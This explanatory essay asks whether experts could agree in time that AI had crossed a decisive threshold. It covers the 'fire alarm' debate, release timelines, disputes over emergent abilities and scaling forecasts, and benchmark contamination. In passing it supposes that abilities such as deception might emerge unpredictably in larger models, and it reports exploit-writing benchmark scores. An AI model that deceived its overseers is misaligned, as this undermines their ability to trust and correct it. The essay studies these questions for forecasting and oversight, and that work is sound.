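# Disputed AI Results and Whether Experts Could Agree in Time That a Decisive Threshold Had Been Crossed

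## Why agreement among experts matters, and how fast it would have to come

Experts regularly dispute what landmark results in artificial intelligence (AI) show. When a company reports that its new model has passed a hard test, for example, some researchers read the score as a sign of broad ability, while others suspect that the model had seen the answers or that the test measures something narrower than its name suggests. Researchers usually have time to settle such disputes, and arguing about them is how they find errors. They might have much less time if AI reached a decisive threshold, meaning a level of capability that would justify urgent action by developers or governments. Someone would then have to recognise that AI had crossed the threshold early enough to act on it.

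Many people who worry about catastrophic risk from AI expect the danger to be concentrated around the time when systems match human experts, particularly AI researchers. Once AI can do the research that improves AI, progress could speed up sharply. Ajeya Cotra, then a senior adviser at the funder Open Philanthropy, told the 80,000 Hours podcast in October 2025 that advances that would otherwise take ten years or more might then arrive in a year or two, or even six months. People in the field call this period crunch time. Based on their public statements, Cotra thinks OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all plan to rely increasingly on AI systems to make later systems safe.

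Cotra is fairly optimistic about that plan, but says it requires a period of at least six months or so in which AI is already very useful for safety research and still controllable. People also have to be able to notice that they are approaching this period. If a system went from ordinary to vastly superhuman within days or weeks, she says, "You wouldn't even notice probably before it's too late." It is also unclear what the companies would do if they did notice. Rob Wiblin, who hosted the interview, observed that none of them has committed to moving a specific amount of AI labour to protective work.

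### How an AI result reaches the public

A developer first trains a model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text and other data to answer questions or carry out tasks on a computer. The developer then runs the model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules that people use to compare models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for some "phenomenon". In GSM8K, for example, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer school word problems, and the metric is whether the model's answer exactly matches the correct one.

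The score depends on the model and on its harness, the software that controls what the model sees, remembers and can use during the test. It also depends on elicitation, the effort to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools and settings, which varies between testers. Anyone who doubts a low score can therefore ask whether the testers tried hard enough. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI evaluators, lists elicitation experiments among the ordinary steps of a test, along with writing and debugging the code.

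OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The company's page *GPT-6 Astra* reported near-perfect benchmark scores and claimed that the model was the most intelligent in the world. At the press briefing, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further and said he personally believed that the company had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI). The term usually means AI with broad, human-level ability, but it has no agreed definition or test. Brockman left users to decide whether Astra met the definition and ended with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

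Inferring a claim that large from a benchmark score leaves a lot of room for error. One familiar problem is contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes a benchmark's questions or answers, and which can inflate the model's score. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched a programme in July 2026 that tests models on data they cannot have encountered before, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

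Hiding a test's questions does not solve the other familiar problem, construct validity, which is whether a test measures what its makers say it measures. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. The exam uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model that does well on it may still fail with larger numbers. In their study, 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the articles defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions (47.8%) were contested. Only 53% offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models. The reviewers also sometimes disagreed with each other. On the 46 articles that were each read by two reviewers, agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

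### The argument that no alarm will sound

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that no result would be striking enough to remove these doubts and make everyone act. He starts from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Of eight groups of three students, five did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who feigned calm reacted only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky thinks this happens because nobody wants to look panicky, so each student glances at the others, sees people who are also trying to look calm, and stays put.

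On his account, a fire alarm ends this by creating common knowledge: everyone knows the alarm is ringing, everyone knows that everyone else knows, and so on. People can then walk out without looking foolish. The effect has little to do with evidence, since most alarms are false and smoke under a door is a better sign of fire.

Yudkowsky claims that the warning signs from AI will always be open to dispute. The first impressive feats that machines achieve tend to be the ones whose difficulty people had most overestimated, so people learn from each feat both that AI is better and that the task was easier than they had thought. An expert who wants to discount a result can therefore nearly always find a respectable way to do it. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned mostly that chess was easier for machines than they had thought. Yudkowsky believed that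 AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, owed more to general methods, but granted that anyone could publicly argue the opposite.

Yudkowsky also distrusts experts' sense of how far off a breakthrough is. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, but he oversaw the first one three years later. These were the people closest to the work, and everyone else had less evidence to judge by. At one conference, most of a panel of leading researchers agreed that AGI was very distant. Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident AI could not manage within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers. One was a high score on Winograd schemas, sentences in which only common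 sense shows what a pronoun refers to. Within months a new method had raised scores from 50–60% to about 70%, still short of the 80% that the panellist had ruled out.

The essay ends with a test for readers who believe that AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within some number of years but feel too uncertain to act. They imagine that everyone on Earth shares their belief and thinks it proper to act on it. If acting then feels much easier, they were hesitating because other people didn't agree, not because of the odds.

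### Grace's reply, and the record since

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, agreed with about half of Yudkowsky's essay and tentatively accepted that embarrassment slows people down. But she disputed its account of how fire alarms work, and doubted that the lack of one for AGI matters so much. Grace (2021), in *Beyond fire alarms*, points out that real fire alarms often don't do what Yudkowsky says they do. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, participants who had company stayed in their seats even though an alarm was sounding as well. She thinks people usually escape dangers through gradual escalation. Someone remarks on a smell, someone else agrees, a third person goes to look, and concern rises or fades as they compare impressions. Worry about the ozone layer and about recombinant DNA grew this way from a few people to many, without a single event that made everyone feel free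 to act at once.

Grace suspects that when fire alarms do get people to leave a building, authority is much of the reason. A university has decided in advance that students must leave when the alarm rings, and whoever wrote that rule, long before any fire, risked no embarrassment by being cautious. She therefore advises people who want an alarm for AI to build one by choosing measurable benchmarks ahead of time, getting authoritative agreement on what they mean and what precautions they call for, and publishing how far away they are.

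She also reports a detail of the original experiment that embarrassment does not easily explain. The students who stayed said they had decided it was not a fire, not that they had feared looking silly. Many took the smoke for steam or air-conditioning vapour, and two, in different groups, thought it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. If they were sincere, being with others had changed what they believed they were seeing. The same could happen to experts, and asking them in private would then not help much, because social pressure would already have changed what they honestly thought of the evidence.

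The record so far partly supports both Yudkowsky and Grace. If any single statement could work as an alarm, it should have been Brockman's, since he was the president of a leading developer announcing the AGI era to reporters, but even he left the question open. That fits Yudkowsky's view. But Yudkowsky seems to have been wrong to expect that the heads of major research groups would go on mocking the worry almost to the end. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told readers of his newsletter that he now believed they were living in the time when AI research would be automated from end to end. Clark (2026) called this a "reluctant view" in *Import AI 455* because the implications were so large. In July more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according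 to the think tank IFP. This is the escalation Grace described, with insiders going first. Yudkowsky's own side now puts its point more mildly. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, on the website of his book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states only that it is "not clear how much more warning we're ever going to get".

The weak point in Grace's account is speed. The Montreal Protocol came thirteen years after the first scientific warning about the ozone layer in 1974. Grace concedes that the usual process does not look obviously up to the challenge, and she says in a footnote that she suspects the coordinated moment to act on AI will come too late.

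Her idea of a built alarm has fared better than Yudkowsky expected. He doubted that anyone would propose one that others would accept. OpenAI has since written danger levels into its safety policy. Axios reported that the company slowed the release of Astra to add safety testing after determining that the model's hacking abilities could reach the level it calls "critical". OpenAI both wrote the rule and judged whether it applied, which is a serious limitation. Still, a threshold set in advance changed what a developer did, without anyone first having to agree on whether AGI had arrived.

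### Four kinds of disagreement

"Experts disagree" can describe quite different situations. Suppose a developer announces that its model has scored 95% on a hard mathematics benchmark.

People may disagree over the facts, such as whether the model really got that score, which harness it used, and whether it had already seen the answers. Outsiders with access can settle this, sometimes within days, by checking logs, rerunning the test and trying new questions.

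Experts may accept the score but disagree over what the test measures. Perhaps the problems test recall of known techniques more than the reasoning the benchmark is named for. Someone then has to design a new test that distinguishes recall from reasoning, since rerunning the old one would not help, and the other side has to accept the new test as fair.

Experts may seem to agree when they actually disagree over what a word means. Cotra told 80,000 Hours about a panel of investors, technologists and safety researchers in New York in 2024. The moderator defined AGI as AI that can do everything humans can do, and asked who thought it more likely than not by 2030. Seven or eight of about ten people raised their hands. Later, eight of the ten said that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the next ten years. When Cotra asked how both could be true, they backed away from the definition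 and said that in a sense AGI already existed. A survey that asked only the first question would have recorded a strong consensus that did not exist.

Finally, people may agree on all of this and still disagree about what to do. Grace notes that when an alarm convinces everyone to go and take a look, the person who thinks it is time to jump out of the window is as isolated as before. Even if people agree on everything today's models can do, the policies they favor depend heavily on how fast they expect change to come. In Cotra's experience, people who want to speed AI up tend to expect its benefits to take 50 or 100 years to spread, and would like that to take 35. People worried about catastrophe often expect upheaval within a few years or even months, and would like it to take ten years.

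### How quick is quickly enough

Judging by recent releases, experts would have about 75 days to settle a dispute over a model before its developer replaced it. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. ARC Prize, an organisation that tests AI models on puzzles and lists the results by date, lists its successor, GPT-6.2, under 17 November, 75 days later. On the same list, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was followed by version 5.1 after 84 days, and by version 5.2 another 69 days after that.

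Such a dispute can still be useful, because it may expose a flaw in a test that people go on using or settle a question about a whole family of models. But it comes too late for any decision about whether to release that particular model, and it uses up time that may be scarce. If crunch time lasts six months to a year, the minimum Cotra hopes for, 75 days of argument would take up between a fifth and two fifths of it. The 75-day yardstick is probably generous, because it reflects the pace of late 2026. If AI came to do most AI research, the gap between models could shrink just when judgement was needed most.

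How long agreement takes also depends on who has to agree. A fire alarm in Yudkowsky's sense requires all experts to agree and to know that the others agree, so one respected sceptic can prevent it. Cotra has in mind roughly agreement among most experts, which is easier to reach. She pictures an alarm about runaway AI progress as a conversation across society, like the one about Covid, or the weeks of argument after Joe Biden's poor debate performance in 2024 that ended with his leaving the ticket. She thinks it would carry great weight if a known sceptic, such as the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, looked at the data and changed his mind.

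A developer or a minister who has to decide next week needs only the few people whose advice counts to agree. OpenAI could slow Astra without persuading anyone outside the company. Preparation would help such a group, and Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* urges people to study the likely challenges early so that they can get up to speed faster when decisions are due. But Cotra doubts that a government office of ten or even fifty people could interpret the evidence quickly enough, or that others would listen if it did.

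Experts would also not all have the same evidence. Cotra does not expect benchmarks alone to provide the warning, because top models come to score so close to the maximum that the test no longer distinguishes them, and researchers write a harder one. She would instead trust a measured rise in how fast a company's own researchers make discoveries, a signal she calls very late but very clear. Companies have commercial reasons to keep that figure private. A developer's own staff may therefore be able to agree soonest, but they would then have to convince a government that has not seen their data.

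## Do abilities appear suddenly, or does the scoring make it look that way?

Developers would like to know what a large model will be able to do before they train it. If dangerous abilities grow gradually with size, developers can measure them in small models and extend the trend. If they appear suddenly, someone could enlarge a harmless model and get a dangerous one without warning. Researchers have argued since 2022 over which happens, and much of the dispute is about how testers score the answers.

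A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pretraining, the main phase of its training, it learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts, and is higher when the model gave less probability to the token that came next. Loss falls very regularly as developers increase a model's scale, meaning the computation they spend on training it or the number of its parameters, the adjustable values inside it. Researchers call these regularities scaling laws. But no one can tell from a model's loss whether it can do arithmetic or write a computer virus.

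### The jumps that started the dispute

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of cases in which performance did not improve smoothly as models grew. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extending the trend from the smaller models would not have predicted it. The score stays close to random guessing up to some scale, then rises well above chance. For example, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored near zero on a test of simple arithmetic, mostly three-digit sums, until it reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA did so until it reached 68 billion.

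Many of the examples came from few-shot prompting, in which the tester puts a few solved problems before a question without further training the model. The tasks included unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Other examples were techniques that helped only large models. For instance, having a model write out its reasoning before answering beat asking for the answer directly only once models reached around 100 billion parameters.

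Scores that stay flat as models grow can mislead experts. On Word in Context, which tests whether a model understands what a word means in a given sentence, the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance when shown one example. Its developers suggested that the model's architecture or training objective might be the reason, and proposed building a different kind of model. Google's PaLM later beat chance with the same general kind of model, scaled up to 540 billion parameters.

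This worried people concerned with safety because dangerous abilities might arrive in the same way. A team testing a small model for hacking skill would find none and have no trend to extend. Wei and colleagues mention deception and producing harmful content among the risks that might appear only in future models. They also list dozens of tasks that no model could yet do, any of which might become possible with further scaling.

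### How steady improvement can look like a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) proposed instead that the models had been improving steadily and that the researchers' choice of metric had made the improvement look sudden. The argument takes a few lines of algebra.

Suppose that the loss on each token falls smoothly as the number of parameters, N, grows. One illustrative formula is loss = (N/c)^α, where c is a positive constant and α is negative. The loss on a token is minus the logarithm of the probability, p, that the model gives to the correct token, so p = exp(−loss). As the loss falls smoothly towards zero, p therefore rises smoothly towards 1.

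Now suppose that an answer is L tokens long and that the tester gives credit only when every token is right. This is called exact match. If the model's chance of getting one token right does not depend on whether it got the others right, its chance of getting all of them right is p multiplied by itself L times, or p^L. A tester could instead count the wrong tokens, and would expect to find L × (1 − p) of them. For an answer of ten tokens, the two methods give these results:

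| Chance that each token is right | Exact-match score | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.80 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

Raising p from 0.50 to 0.80 removes three of the model's five errors but adds only 11 points to its exact-match score. Raising p from 0.80 to 0.99 removes about two more errors and adds almost 80 points.

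Short tests and gaps between model sizes can also make the jump look sharper. At p = 0.50 the model would answer about one question in a thousand correctly, so it would usually score zero on a test of 100 questions. Researchers also often have only a few models to compare. Schaeffer and colleagues could query four members of the GPT-3 family, and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next, so a steady improvement between those two sizes would look like a jump.

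The derivation relies on two assumptions. The first is that tokens are independent, which the authors say is false, though they found that the approximation still reproduced the general shape of the published curves. The second is that loss on the task being tested falls smoothly. Scaling laws describe average loss over a large amount of text, and loss on three-digit sums could behave differently. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether the explanation fits real models.

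### Three tests of the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested the GPT-3 family on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Under exact match, the models showed the familiar jump when the answer had four or five digits. The researchers then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens that would have to be added, deleted or changed to get the right answer. The jump disappeared, and performance improved steadily with model size. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest models got answers exactly right at a rate above chance. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^L predicts.

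The researchers also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks from which many of the claimed jumps came. Of its 39 preferred metrics, at most five showed any sign of emergence. Exact match and multiple-choice grade accounted for more than 92% of the cases in a list of emergent abilities that Wei had compiled by hand. Multiple-choice grade gives full credit if the model puts the most probability on the right option and none otherwise. The 92% figure is weaker evidence if testers also use these two metrics most often. But LaMDA's outputs were available, so the researchers could check some cases directly. They took tasks on which its score had jumped under multiple-choice grade and rescored them with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the truth. Those jumps disappeared too.

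For the third test, they tried to create jumps in image models, where nobody seemed to have reported any. They trained small networks to reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead measured the share of photographs with an error below a fixed cut-off, an "ability" to reconstruct images suddenly appeared. They got the same effect with handwritten characters by giving credit only when a model classified every character in a set correctly. This shows that a metric can create a jump on its own, but it doesn't show that every jump in language models arose that way.

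Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They warned in their survey that exact match might disguise gradual gains, and on six BIG-Bench tasks they found that loss improved even among models whose scores were still near chance. They thought this explanation was incomplete, because many jumps occurred on multiple-choice tasks, which don't require the long string of tokens that the p^L argument depends on.

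### Seeing a jump in advance

A year after the survey, Wei replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that people often care about exact success. Someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but giving it partial credit doesn't help show whether the model can add. Exact success also matters for many dangerous abilities, since an attack program that is 95% correct may not run.

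This is a good reason to report exact scores, but it doesn't answer the claim that the scores were predictable. If p rises steadily in small models, a developer could use it to estimate when p^L will become large. Wei granted that a smooth measure would be very valuable if it let people do this, but he had seen no substantial evidence that it could. He also showed that some measures expected to change smoothly did not. When models transcribed words from the phonetic alphabet, even their loss had a large kink. By his account, researchers could predict GPT-4's loss on some evaluations from models with roughly a thousandth of its training compute, but could not predict some other behaviours even from models with half the compute.

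Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found stronger evidence for real thresholds. They trained more than 30 models of 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same collection of text, and tested them on 12 sets of questions in English and Chinese. Models with the same pretraining loss performed about equally well, whatever their size. On eight of the sets, scores rose steadily as loss fell. On the other four, made up of exam questions and school maths problems, scores stayed at the level of guessing until loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise.

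They found the same threshold on the exam questions when they used continuous measures, including the Brier score. Their explanation is a reason for caution about the rescoring of LaMDA. On a question with four options, a model that gives each option a probability of 25% gets a Brier score of 0.75, where lower is better. A model that is confidently wrong can improve its score to 0.75 just by becoming less confident. Brier scores can therefore improve steadily while the model still answers no better than chance.

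A loss of 2.2 is of little use as a warning. Loss depends on the training text and on how the developer divides it into tokens, so one developer's 2.2 is not comparable with another's. Du and colleagues also found the threshold by looking back at models that had already crossed it. They do not say whether there is another threshold or where it would be.

The three researchers who wrote the "mirage" paper soon studied prediction themselves, with six others. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) examined five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. The researchers' explanation is that a multiple-choice score depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers as well as the right one. Suppose a model gives the correct option, out of four, a probability of 0.4.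 If it splits the other 0.6 evenly among the wrong options, the correct option is the most probable and the model scores 1. If it puts all 0.6 on one wrong option, it scores 0. Forecasting the score therefore requires predicting how the probabilities of particular wrong answers will change with scale, and those probabilities fluctuate a lot.

The team measured how much predictability is lost when the right answer is compared with the other options. On a benchmark of school science questions, the raw probability of the right answer tracked training compute closely (a correlation above 0.75) for about 90% of the questions. With the comparison, that fell to only 40%. Switching to the Brier score, which had made LaMDA's jumps disappear in 2023, did not restore the predictability. A curve can evidently look smooth once all the models are plotted and still be hard to extend to the next one.

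### The part played by chance

Most graphs of ability against scale show one model of each size. But training starts from random parameter values, which are determined by a number called the seed. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes, the models split into one group that could handle the longer sums and another that mostly couldn't. Depending on the seed, a graph of performance against size could show a steady climb or a sudden jump. The share of models that succeeded mostly rose gradually with size. The two groups remained when the researchers replaced exact-match scoring with a continuous measure of loss.

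They found something similar in a real language model, the half-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. They made 80 copies, reset the final layer of each at random, and trained them further on news text mixed with some MMLU questions. With one mixture, some copies scored near zero and the rest scored at least 25%, which is the level of guessing. The copies near zero had failed to learn to answer in multiple-choice format. The jump therefore largely reflected whether a copy had learned the format, which is easy to miss when the graph is labelled as a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. When they repeated the experiment with a model three times as large, every copy scored around the level of guessing or better.

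If large models behave like this, both sides were partly wrong. The jumps would be real, since a given model either learns the skill or doesn't, but there would be no fixed size at which models learn it. A forecaster could at best give the odds that a model will learn the skill, and a developer who can afford only one full training run would see only one of the possible outcomes. Training many large models from different seeds costs too much, so nobody knows how far the finding extends.

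In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked inside models for the cause of sudden gains in ability. They used Pythia, a set of small open models with copies saved at many points in training, and studied ten training runs with different random seeds at each size. One task was to continue a sequence that had appeared earlier in the text. Some of the smaller models never learned it. At the two largest sizes, 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten learned it, though at different points in training. Larger models learned it earlier on average. In the run they plotted, the probability of the right token stayed tiny for a long time and then rose sharply between two saved copies.

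The rise coincided with a change in the model's attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens it uses. When the researchers took attention patterns from the copy saved just after the jump and inserted them into the copy saved just before it, most of the missing performance returned. The answer was a single token, so p^L cannot explain the jump, and something in the model really had changed abruptly. But these are very simple skills in models far smaller than the ones people worry about.

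### How far ahead forecasts now reach

Sudden jumps are only one reason forecasts fail. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on 18 (39%). On the rest, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, were too noisy to interpret, showed no trend, or jumped. Small changes in the set-up also mattered. One test of common sense produced an irregular curve in one study and a clean one in another that used different models and a different number of answer choices. Lourie, Hu and Cho add that better methods may overcome these problems.

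Two papers from early 2026 describe the field differently. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) says that predicting abilities reliably is still a challenge, while *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that accuracy often follows simple laws under controlled conditions. Both can be true, because a developer has much more control over its own series of models than an outsider has over a collection from many companies.

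The hardest case is a task on which every existing model is still guessing. For such tasks, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, gave small models extra training on the task itself, which made the ability appear at a lower level of general skill. More training data lowered that level further. They measured this shift for different amounts of data, then extended the curve back towards zero to estimate when a model would manage the task without special training. In some cases this worked for models with up to four times the compute of the small ones. That is a short distance, since PaLM's largest version used roughly ten times the compute of the next one down.

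van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, got much further by giving the models help. One of their methods shows a model the first part of a worked solution, and another shows the whole solution with some words blanked out. With enough help, even a model that normally scores near zero gets some questions right. More help turned out to act much like more scale, so the researchers could fit a single S-shaped curve to a weighted sum of the two. They then set the help to zero and read off what a larger model should score on the ordinary test.

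In their most detailed experiment, they used a method in which a stronger model steers a weaker one's choice of words. They predicted the largest model's score on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, to within 3 percentage points, using models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. The true score was 25.9%, and a standard forecast from the same small models was 13 points too low. Across several model families and three benchmarks, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

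Two of the authors, Percy Liang and Tatsunori Hashimoto, had also co-written the 2022 survey that called such abilities unpredictable. Their new result considerably weakens that claim for ordinary benchmarks. It also supports Zhao and colleagues on the importance of chance. The average error in the detailed experiment was 3.3 points with several seeds for most sizes, but 10.2 points with a single seed at each size.

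A safety team would need more than this method. It requires questions with worked solutions, which are hard to write for abilities that no model or person has yet shown. The researchers tested it on existing models, most of which scored low on maths and exam questions, and did not try it on safety evaluations. They suggest that a tester could replay part of a successful attack and let the model finish it. That might give early warning of hacking skill, but it still needs to be tested.

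### What people took "mirage" to mean

Researchers on both sides came to accept that the choice of metric can make an improvement look sudden. Wei acknowledged the evidence for this on some tasks. Alex Tamkin of Anthropic praised Schaeffer and his co-authors for breaking multistep tasks into parts, but said, "We can't say that all of these jumps are a mirage," according to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* The computer scientist Tianshi Li told the magazine that the abilities were still unpredictable in one sense, because the paper did not explain how to predict which metrics would show a sudden improvement, or when.

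Even the narrower point took ten months, from the survey to the reply, which is long compared with the 75 days between recent models. OpenAI released GPT-4 in that time. Schaeffer and colleagues could move even that quickly on arithmetic because anyone could query GPT-3. For most other model families they had only published scores, since the developers had not released the outputs. In 2025 Zhao and colleagues were still describing two opposing camps.

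Within days, a news article from the authors' own university gave the public a simpler story. Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023) dropped the question mark from the paper's title. More than 1,000 technology leaders had recently signed an open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments, partly because of unpredictable "emergent capabilities". The article said readers could perhaps set that concern aside. One heading declared artificial general intelligence foreseeable, and the text below it quoted Schaeffer: "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming."

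The paper contains no evidence about AGI. It covers arithmetic, BIG-Bench scores and some small image models, and Schaeffer and colleagues state that nothing in it should be read as claiming that language models cannot display emergent abilities. They also toned down some of their wording before publication. In an early version they wrote that researchers' metrics "created" emergent abilities, but in the conference version they wrote that metrics can explain the observations without any fundamental change in the models. By June 2024, thirteen months after the article promised that people would see AGI coming, all three of them had co-written an explanation of why scores on a multiple-choice test were so hard to predict.

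## Charges that models had seen the test answers

Both sides of the dispute over sudden abilities assumed that the models had worked out their answers. Critics of a high score often suspect contamination instead, meaning that the model is partly reproducing answers from its training data. Several investigations since 2024 have confirmed such leaks. They also repeatedly found broken questions, which had made models look weaker than they were.

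### How answers get into a model

Leaks can happen without anyone intending to cheat. Developers gather training text from the web, where people post and discuss benchmark questions and their solutions. Some benchmarks also draw their tasks from public material. SWE-bench, for example, asks models to fix bugs in open-source software, and the programmers who first fixed those bugs put their code online.

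Developers try to filter test questions and answers out of training data. A common method deletes any document that shares long runs of words with a benchmark. This catches copies but can miss a paraphrase, or the same math problem with different names and numbers. Another method deletes text that is too close in meaning to the test questions, but someone has to decide how to tell disguised copies from ordinary practice material.

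A model can also gain an advantage on questions it has never seen. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) suggests that developers may collect training problems that resemble a benchmark's, or save several versions of a model during training and keep the one that scores best. This isn't always improper, and OpenAI openly trained its o3 model on public tasks from the ARC puzzles. But it makes a score weaker evidence of how the model would handle unfamiliar problems.

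### A twin for a school maths test

The most direct check is to write a new test of the same kind and difficulty and see whether models do worse on it. Zhang and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, did this for GSM8K, the set of school word problems that OpenAI published in 2021. Their version, GSM1k, has 1,205 new problems, which people wrote without help from language models. The project cost about $180,000.

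The comparison works only if the two tests are equally hard. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and had to write a new one that took the same number of steps. Someone else then solved it without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers threw the problem out if the two answers differed. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,375 passed all the checks. The researchers then dropped 170 of those so that the answers would be about as large as GSM8K's, because models make more mistakes with bigger numbers.

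They then checked the match on people. Shown four old problems and a new one, annotators picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would have given 20%. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones, so GSM1k may be slightly easier. These are some of the results for models:

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | −8.0 |
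| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 82.6% | 75.4% | −7.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | −6.2 |
| Mixtral 8x22B Instruct | 87.2% | 84.6% | −2.6 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | −0.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% | +0.1 |
| GPT-4 | 91.1% | 92.3% | +1.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | +2.2 |

Both sides could cite the comparison between the old test and the new one. A sceptic could point out that in two families of models, Microsoft's Phi and Mistral's, nearly every member did better on the old test. Someone who trusted the scores could answer that the strongest models did almost as well on the new test, and that even the models whose scores dropped most had real skill. Phi-2 lost about 6 points but still solved just over half of the new problems.

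Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations for the strongest models' results. Developers may have filtered their training data more carefully, or the models may have become good enough at school arithmetic that seeing the answers made no difference. The researchers lean towards the second because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. If they are right, a twin test can miss contamination entirely, because a model that had read every GSM8K question might still show no gap.

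A gap doesn't prove that a model saw the questions, either. The researchers measured the probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8K, since models tend to assign higher probability to text they have trained on. Models that assigned it higher probability tended to have larger drops, but the relationship was loose (a rank correlation of 0.36). The developers of the Llemma models had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data, yet those models showed almost no drop. Math-Shepherd dropped by 7 points without much sign of having memorised the text. The researchers suspect that it picked up GSM8K's lines of reasoning from a second model that graded its work during training.

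The choice of prompt also mattered. With a different set of worked examples, one version of Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 3.5 points lower on the new problems than on GSM8K, compared with half a point lower with the standard prompt. DeepSeek's maths model went from scoring 3 points higher on the new problems to 6 points lower, and its GSM8K score rose from 19% to 76%. The overall pattern held, but these shifts make a small drop in a single model weak evidence that it had seen the test answers.

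GSM1k also came late. By June 2024 the top models were scoring above 95% on GSM8K, which left little room to measure further progress.

### Comparing dates and testing memory

An easier approach is to compare a model's scores on old tasks with its scores on tasks that appeared after its training data ends. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which had scored 100% on the test, the company worried that the model had read about those flaws. On a new version built from flaws from the previous three months, Astra scored 39%. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 78.5% to 5.5%.

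Astra's 61-point drop may partly reflect newer flaws being harder to exploit, so it can't be taken as the share Astra had memorised. Separating the two effects would require matching the sets for difficulty, as Zhang and colleagues did, or testing a model that had seen neither set. The new test still shows that Astra could attack many recent flaws and was far better at it than Sol, which may be enough for a decision about safeguards.

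Investigators can also try to make a model recite the answer. OpenAI did this with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, and published the results in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). OpenAI gave GPT-5 the details of each task and up to 15 turns to elicit them from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. When a model seemed to have memorized much of a task, a separate model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed the answer.

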